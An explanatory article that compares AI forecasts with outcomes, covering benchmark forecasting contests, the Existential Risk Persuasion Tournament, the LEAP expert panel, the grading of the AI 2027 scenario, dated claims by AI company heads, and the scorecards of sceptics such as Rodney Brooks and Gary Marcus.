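Such scoring would help show which wording produces better forecasts. The median ten-year probabilities that AI Impacts published for the fixed-years group add up to about 13 of 32 tasks. The fixed-probabilities group expected more, with medians that put 9 tasks at 90% or higher within ten years and another 19 at 50% or higher. Even at exactly 90% and 50%, those chances add up to about 18 tasks.

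The effect of the wording varies by task. When Levermore compared ten tasks, the fixed-years wording produced later forecasts than the fixed-probabilities wording for five, the same forecast for three and earlier ones for two. One of the five was writing a song good enough for the US Top 40, which the fixed-probabilities group thought 50% likely within ten years and the fixed-years group thought 27.5% likely.

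A rough count already comes close to the lower total of 13. Levermore's ten milestones, the school essay and the Putnam competition make 12. The other 20 tasks include translating as well as an amateur who speaks both languages, handling telephone banking, and reading a text aloud as convincingly as a voice actor. AI has improved at all three since 2023, and the count would pass 13 if a judge accepted just two of the 20. The fixed-years forecasts were therefore probably too late on the whole. Whether the count has reached 18 depends on tasks that nobody has judged systematically since 2023, including most of the games.

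## Forecasting contests and expert panels, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, several organisations have run forecasting contests with questions about AI due within a few years. Most of the questions are about the highest score any AI will reach by a given day on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, so scoring the forecasts takes less judgment than it did for the 2016 milestones. A forecast score that is too low is also too late, because AI reaches that score before the forecaster expected. Contestants in 2021 and 2022 mostly made this error. People who answered a survey at the end of 2024 came close on most benchmarks, but they expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did.

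### Steinhardt's contest on benchmark scores

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on four benchmarks. Contestants forecast the record score on each at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, and each question had $5,000 in prizes. They gave whole probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central estimates. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022):

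| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images that someone has altered to mislead the AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

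The MATH and MMLU results were in the far tails of the contestants' distributions. The other two results were somewhat in the tails, but contestants had given results like them a real chance. Three of the four forecasts were too late, and the one about resistance to misleading images was too early.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the record reached 69.6% by June 2023, and contestants had expected only about 52% by June 2025, so their forecasts would have been too late regardless of which day the first round ended.

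Hypermind also limited how wide a range contestants could give, which may have made them look more overconfident than they were. Eli Lifland, a contestant with a strong forecasting record, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above the level he thought it had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026, with no limit on the range. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the record would be above 50.3% by then, but the record passed that level three years early.

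One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores rise after a new benchmark is published. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the top score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The jump on MATH was almost the same size, so it had a precedent, but one case isn't enough to tell how common such jumps are.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. In 2021, he was surprised that contestants thought AI would pass 50% on MATH by 2025, since most people would score less than that. He suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have forecast even less accurately. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

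Steinhardt partly changed his mind after the second round (*AI Forecasting Two Years In*, 2023). In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated the MATH record and slightly underestimated the MMLU record, but both results were close to the middle of his distributions. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, did slightly better. Hypermind's contestants did reasonably well on MATH but again missed MMLU by a wide margin, even though they had a month longer to answer. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median of 72.5% was too low, because combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

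Steinhardt acknowledges that two benchmarks are too few to rank forecasters reliably, but his results suggest that people can correct a bias toward late dates within a year of seeing how large it is. The results also made him more confident in experts. The poor predictions he remembered from colleagues were casual remarks in hallways, while the experts whose forecasts he examined in 2023 had given numbers and could win a little money. He added that experts who choose to register forecasts may forecast better than those who don't.

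### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those experts had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of expert judgement, organised the tournament. It brought together specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on world politics. The tournament had four stages, and participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

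Sources agree that 169 people took part in the tournament but differ on how many were experts. The institute's report lists 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, while *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary on an online forum, lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The institute's count is more likely to be right because the institute ran the tournament.

The tournament had 172 questions, many of them about the distant future. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known, and the institute scored the forecasts. Its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives these average probabilities for the AI results that actually occurred:

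| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this about a one-in-forty chance, and experts about one in twelve.

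These percentages are easy to misread because a forecaster can't give every result a high probability when scores could fall anywhere in a wide range. If the figures are the chances of a result at least as good as the real one, an unbiased group should average about 50% over many questions, because half the results would land in the upper half of its distribution. By that standard, the experts also fell well short, though by much less than the superforecasters.

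Four questions is also a small sample, and the questions were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all of them. The table is good evidence that both groups underestimated how fast language models would improve between 2022 and 2025, but weaker evidence about how either group would forecast the next change in AI.

The experts may have done better partly because they followed the news in their field. Steinhardt points out that in the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters were 95% sure that the MATH record would be no higher than 55% in 2024. Minerva reached about 50% around the time they were answering, and many evidently hadn't taken it into account. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage, but not enough. AI researchers in the 2022 survey made a similar mistake when they forecast that AI would need years to do things it could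 already do.

Experts' better central estimates did not save them from overconfidence. Steinhardt tested this in 2023, before the tournament's questions for 2024 had come due, by using the newer Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the result. Participants had given a 5% chance that each record would end up above a certain level. Metaculus put the chance at much more than that:

| Chance, according to Metaculus, that the 2024 record would pass the group's 5% level | MATH | MMLU |
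|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

### The same experts' errors on green technology

In the same tournament, forecasts of climate technology erred in the opposite direction. Both groups expected too much progress by 2024 on two measures:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
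| Carbon dioxide that machines removed from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The median expert overestimated carbon removal by a factor of 60 and the median superforecaster by a factor of 32, so both forecasts were too early.

Experts in both fields expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. This pattern fits the earlier argument about selection bias among AI researchers, but the tournament can't prove it, because the AI and climate specialists were different people and their fields differ in other ways. For example, software can improve as soon as a company trains a better model, whereas removing carbon from the air requires someone to pay for and build large machines. The tournament does show that an expert's early date can be right in one field and badly wrong in another,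 even under the same rules and rewards.

### Experts, superforecasters, the public and simple rules

Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. One standard deviation is a typical distance between an individual's score and the average. The experts did better on AI but did not lead overall, partly because the questions also covered other topics, such as green technology.

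The institute put the same questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some combination of knowledge, practice and effort therefore improves forecasts, even though subject experts and skilled general forecasters scored similarly in the tournament.

Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, set a harder standard. On average, individual participants did not beat either one. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both rules do well on questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The no-change rule would have been useless for AI, since it would have predicted that the MATH record would stay at its 2022 level. Its good overall result is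 therefore weak evidence for using it to forecast timelines.

The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. On the AI questions, most participants' forecasts were too late, so the median was too late as well.

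The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on distant risks deserve most trust. Participants disagreed widely about how likely AI and other dangers are to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the organisers checked whether those who forecast the next three years more accurately tended to give higher or lower estimates. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the short-term records don't help readers decide which long-term estimates to trust.

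More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A survey of people who expected AI soon

The tournament's participants mostly underestimated AI. A survey of forecasts for 2025 tested whether people who expect very fast progress overestimate it. AI Digest, a project of the organisation Sage, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, recruiting them mainly through social media and its newsletter. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which Epoch AI wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports the results.

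The respondents were not typical of AI researchers. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey of researchers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

Respondents could also give an 80% range for each answer, and between 111 and 149 did so on each of the seven questions below.

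| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 matches an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
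| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the December rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasts did well on the benchmarks. Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On average, 81% of the benchmark ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that good calibration would produce. The test is limited, though, because everyone forecast the same five outcomes in a single year.

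The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by accident, because the overall median of 40% combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. In the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, point out that o3 had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Their forecasts turned out to be about 30 percentage points too low. People who answered afterwards adjusted to the news quickly but slightly too far, and their forecasts were about 10 points too high.

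Outdated information in the questionnaire caused some of the other errors. It gave 35% as the record on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for another OpenAI model. Some respondents also expected companies not to publish high scores on the test. The revenue question used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, so it put the three companies' combined starting revenue at $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents predicted that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the higher figure, whereas it actually grew almost fivefold.

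Respondents did less well on the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The Brier score for the three median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The weapons question is open to dispute, because OpenAI changed its risk categories in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues had announced that they would not be able to resolve it. Without it, the score is 0.14. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.)

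This one year of benchmark results doesn't settle whether the respondents' early dates for HLMI are right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that, taken naively, the results suggest the world is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, since the people who expected it then were about right on benchmarks. But people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks equally well, or slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have a late timeline, because they think high scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do a whole job. Ege Erdil, who has a late timeline, takes roughly this view.

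### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, came third in the survey. She made her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high, except for FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was much too low.

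Cotra noted that this reverses the usual criticism that people in AI underestimate progress on tests and overestimate how useful the technology is. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue. She then realised that this made no difference, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was too low, by the growth she expected. She thought her forecast would have been only somewhat too low with a better starting figure.

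In January 2026 she published ten forecasts of what AI could do by the end of the year. She gave five easier tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20%. She checked the forecasts in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

- **Mathematics.** Several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, so they solved its hardest problem, which was the easier task. The harder one was to write a paper fit for a leading journal. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers doubted that it could explain its results well enough without help.
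- **Games.** AI finished two Pokémon games, which Cotra counted as matching a typical ten-year-old. It was still far from the best players of the more complex *Slay the Spire 2*.
- **Game design.** She thought AI could probably produce a crude story game from one paragraph of instructions, but not a very good one.
- **Video.** A coherent four-minute film seemed close, and a festival-quality film of more than ten minutes seemed possible by December.
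- **Organising events.** She was unsure whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and sure that it could not yet plan a wedding.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her own count supports this less than her wording suggests. Her probabilities imply that AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. At a steady pace, it would have completed three by mid-August, about three-fifths of the way through the forecast period. By then it had clearly completed two, probably a third, and arguably a fourth. Her view rests more on how far AI had exceeded what the mathematics tasks required than on how many tasks it had completed.

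She also used AI models to help judge the results, and warned that she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. However, several people whose opinions she respects had told her in January that she expected too much in her forecasts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Cotra's forecasts are one person's, and the people who answered AI Digest's survey volunteered. The Forecasting Research Institute took a more systematic approach in June 2025, when it began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that puts new questions to the same people every month and is due to run until 2028. At its launch the panel had 339 experts:

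- 76 computer scientists, more than half of them professors
- 76 people in the AI industry, of whom 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
- 68 economists
- 119 people who work on AI policy

The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to match the US population. Not everyone answers every survey. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covered AI in science, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part.

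The early results showed little difference between kinds of expert. The institute compared the four groups in pairs on every question about the pace of AI, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the industry did not expect noticeably faster progress. This is evidence against the idea that working in the AI industry by itself leads people to forecast early dates, though only about a quarter of the industry group worked for the five leading companies.

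Individuals within each group disagreed far more. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for at least half the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less.

The public generally expected slower progress than the experts. Its median forecast implied less progress in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. The median expert expected that by 2030, driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips and people would use generative AI in 18% of US working hours. The public's median forecasts were 12% and 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress, as they had in 2022.

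### The three-scenario question

In LEAP's most quoted early result, the institute reported that experts gave rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Panellists had read descriptions of the overall state of AI at that date under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and is better than any human software engineer.

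Readers objected that the panellists had not given probabilities. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding report, panellists predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A predicted share of the vote is different from a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

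Two panellists could both reasonably answer 23% and still disagree about how likely it is that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. One might be sure that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call the progress rapid, which leaves no chance of a majority for that scenario. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will.

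The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. A co-author still defended the method, arguing that asking people to predict the panel's future verdict lets them be rewarded for accuracy on a question with no objective answer. In a later survey the institute avoided the ambiguity by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100.

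Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress. It has AI completing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no slower option, and the label "slow" may have suggested to them that this was the least progress they should expect. The author replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered slower progress, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. But this means people who disagree about what AI can do today may give the same answer for different reasons. The correction fixed the description of the result, but not any effect the scenario's wording had on the answers.

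Another complaint about the institute's summaries came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in when AI will outdo them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company argued that a blog post on that question left out nuances in the full report.

### LEAP's near-term forecasts so far

Few of LEAP's questions have come due, but two forecasts for the end of 2026 already have partial results. One is about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the record score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The institute will therefore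 count the 2026 result as at least 33%, and AI reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two. When the survey began, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The experts still underestimated progress, but a difference of three problems on one small test is weak evidence about AI progress in general.

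The other question concerned the time horizon that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures on software tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes four times out of five. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. These were the median answers:

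| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when the horizon is 50% likely to have reached 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already more than the public's forecast for the whole year. The forecasts were for the longest horizon that any model achieves by 31 December, so the figure can fall only if METR revises its measurements. The record had doubled within three weeks of the start of the survey, but for the median expert to be right, it could rise by only about another 10% in the almost eight months left. All three groups therefore seem likely to have expected progress too late.

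Superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts for the 8-hour horizon, though they usually give later ones. In 2022 they had been more cautious about AI than the experts and less accurate, so some of them may have corrected for that caution.

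## Dated claims that have come due: AI 2027, company heads and sceptics

Predictions that individuals have made for specific dates are easy to check but hard to generalise from, because one person's record may owe a lot to luck. The most detailed example is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, or far better than people at everything, by the end of that year. On most measures, progress has been slower than in the scenario. Several company heads have also named dates that were too early. The best-known sceptics have been right about robots but wrong about some of the things they said language models would never do.

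### How the authors graded AI 2027

AI 2027's authors have said that the scenario was faster than their median forecasts, though close to what most of them considered the single most likely year. Events would therefore probably happen later than in the scenario, even if the authors' probabilities were sound.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its AI 2027 predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that rate, a milestone that the scenario places 13 months after publication would take 20 months.

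The same division gives new dates for the rest of the story:

- Full automation of coding begins around January 2027 in the scenario, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it would take 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, which is December 2027.
- Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% it would take 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, which is mid-2029.

These match the authors' own range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

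The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The authors graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. They averaged within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because they were less sure about what AI would be able to do than about how many chips companies would buy, which is a sensible reason. But at 84%, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2028, a year earlier than at 65%.

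The individual results differed widely:

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue of the leading company, at the rate reached in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI 2027 included a graph forecasting METR's 80% time horizon, but the graph contained an error. The time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in that graph and at 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the forecast.

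The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. They had correctly expected, for example, that general-purpose AI assistants would struggle to find users while specialised coding agents took off. But they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they estimated the real lead at no more than two months. Some of the successes were easy, and the authors admit that their passage about companies training models to follow a written set of principles was already true when they published it.

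In August 2026 they graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, using 75% for their projections. They had also dropped some expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the increase doesn't show that progress had sped up by that much. The descriptions of mid-2026 were less accurate than those of 2025. China's government had not merged its companies' AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure against hackers than in the scenario. The largest numerical error was in how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns.

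### Outside checks and the model behind the dates

The authors chose the predictions, the measures and the method of averaging, and their reputations depend on the result. Although they published their calculations and reported a figure lower than the alternatives, their assessment can't replace an independent one.

Few outsiders have graded AI 2027's predictions, and those who have did so informally. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August had happened by the end of September. It described this as a delay of weeks, not months. A reader replied that four months of predicted progress had therefore taken about five, which is about 80% of the predicted pace. The post also notes that these were the easiest predictions to check.

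The authors' reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Alexander writes that blog and helped write *AI 2027*, so this is not an outside opinion either. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in 2021.

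A more basic problem is that none of these gradings tests the prediction that made the scenario famous. It predicts that AI will begin to do most AI research in early 2027 and that progress will then become extremely fast. Before that point, it describes better products, growing revenue and larger data centres, which many people with late timelines also expected. Accurate predictions about 2025 are therefore good evidence that the authors understand the industry, but weak evidence that this acceleration will happen.

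The authors based that part on a mathematical model, which the blogger titotal, a physicist, criticised at length in June 2025. One objection was to a growth curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next two take 4.5 and 4.05, and infinitely many doublings take 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether AI starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. This means the early date comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve, which a few years of data can't establish. The model's median date for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes.

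The authors, who are known for early dates, replaced this model, but on one measure the new one soon proved too late. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the gain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, a level the AI 2027 scenario reaches five months later. Even the version of their model with the earliest dates had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

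A scenario can be behind on average across many measures but ahead on one. This measure matters most to the scenario, which depends on AI speeding up its own development, but it is also the hardest to observe. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the estimate covers only one company.

### Five claims by company heads

The people who run AI companies seldom give probabilities, and their statements range from forecasts to goals. These are five well-known ones, with their status in November 2026:

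| Who and when | Wording | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Too early |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Too vague to fail |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | In three to six months, AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Too early for the industry, disputed for Anthropic |
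| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI will emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, October 2025 | A goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |

Musk did not define "smarter", but his forecast did not come true under any demanding definition. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored only 57% on the test described earlier that compares AI with a well-educated adult. Musk said "probably", so a single failure does not prove that his probability was wrong.

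Altman's statement about agents contains the word "may", so no outcome could have refuted it. Coding agents did become a large business in 2025. The AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September. But agents for everyday errands found few users. A reader could count the year as a success or a failure for Altman, depending on which product they looked at.

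Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, he was too early, because AI was not writing 90% of all code in September 2025. In October 2025 he claimed that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. Anthropic later reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its products in May 2026. That figure doesn't rule out 90%, but it suggests that his October claim was true of some teams at most. All of these numbers come from Anthropic, and people may still have had to plan, check and correct the code that AI wrote.

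The forecast for "powerful AI" is the most important of the five. Amodei defined the term in an essay as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but criticises the lack of intermediate predictions that people could check. It tries to supply them, and concludes that the forecast is unlikely to come true. With only a few months left, METR found that people still control Anthropic's research and that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. Progress would have to be very fast from there for Amodei's forecast to come true.

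The research intern was a goal rather than a forecast, and Altman warned when he announced it that OpenAI might "totally fail". In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that a person had still needed to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

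A company that meets its own goal has shown less foresight than a forecaster who gets a date right, because the company can spend more to meet the deadline, choose which tasks count and decide when to announce the result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its next target, an AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI would find it harder to use a lenient definition of success for this target, because outsiders should be able to see the system's discoveries if it worked as described.

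### The sceptics' dates

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most careful record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers at the time thought his dates were far too late. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up well but that his dates had been slightly too early overall.

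| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right (language models, 2023) |
| A conversational agent in general use that keeps track of long-term context | 2025 | Too early |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Right |
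| Robots in use that carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | Right |

The last two verdicts came before the deadline. In a later post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared seven predictions correct up to 18 months early because he saw no chance that the events would happen. Nineteen predictions remain, including five about things he doesn't expect before 2050.

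Brooks's verdicts can be disputed in both directions. He was generous to count language models as the successor to deep learning, since they are a form of it, and he admits he had no idea in 2018 that they would be the breakthrough. But he was hard on himself about conversational agents. He argues that language models remember nothing beyond the text in front of them, but by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, and some judges would have accepted that.

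He also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted but not as people had promised. His example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which remote staff sometimes have to help. The category lets him claim he was accurate where a strict judge might disagree. But when he assessed his prediction that no driverless taxi service would cover 50 large American cities before 2028, he relaxed the definition to include Waymo's taxis, which made the prediction more likely to fail.

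The form of the predictions matters more. Most of them say "no earlier than", so they fail only if the event happens before the stated date. A robot that arrives in 2060 satisfies "not before 2028" just as well as one that arrives in 2029. Someone who said "not soon" about everything would have done well on Brooks's list, which consists mainly of machines that must move around in the physical world. The 2016 survey's forecasts for robots were mostly too early, so he was right to expect slow progress there. He made no comparable predictions about mathematics, programming or essay writing, where the survey's forecasts were mostly too late.

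Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is best known for the title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title gives no date or test, so nobody can score it. Less than four months later, the record on the MATH benchmark rose from about 7% to 50%. But Marcus's main complaint was that deep learning systems are unreliable, and they still make mistakes.

His dated claims have done better. In March 2024 he predicted that the rest of the year would bring several models at the level of GPT-4 and a price war, but no huge advance on GPT-4 and no solution to AI's tendency to make things up. This was mostly right, though OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out that September and could be called a large advance. In January 2025, replying to Musk, he correctly predicted that there would be no AGI that year, though that is a safe forecast in most years. A stronger test will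 be his bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

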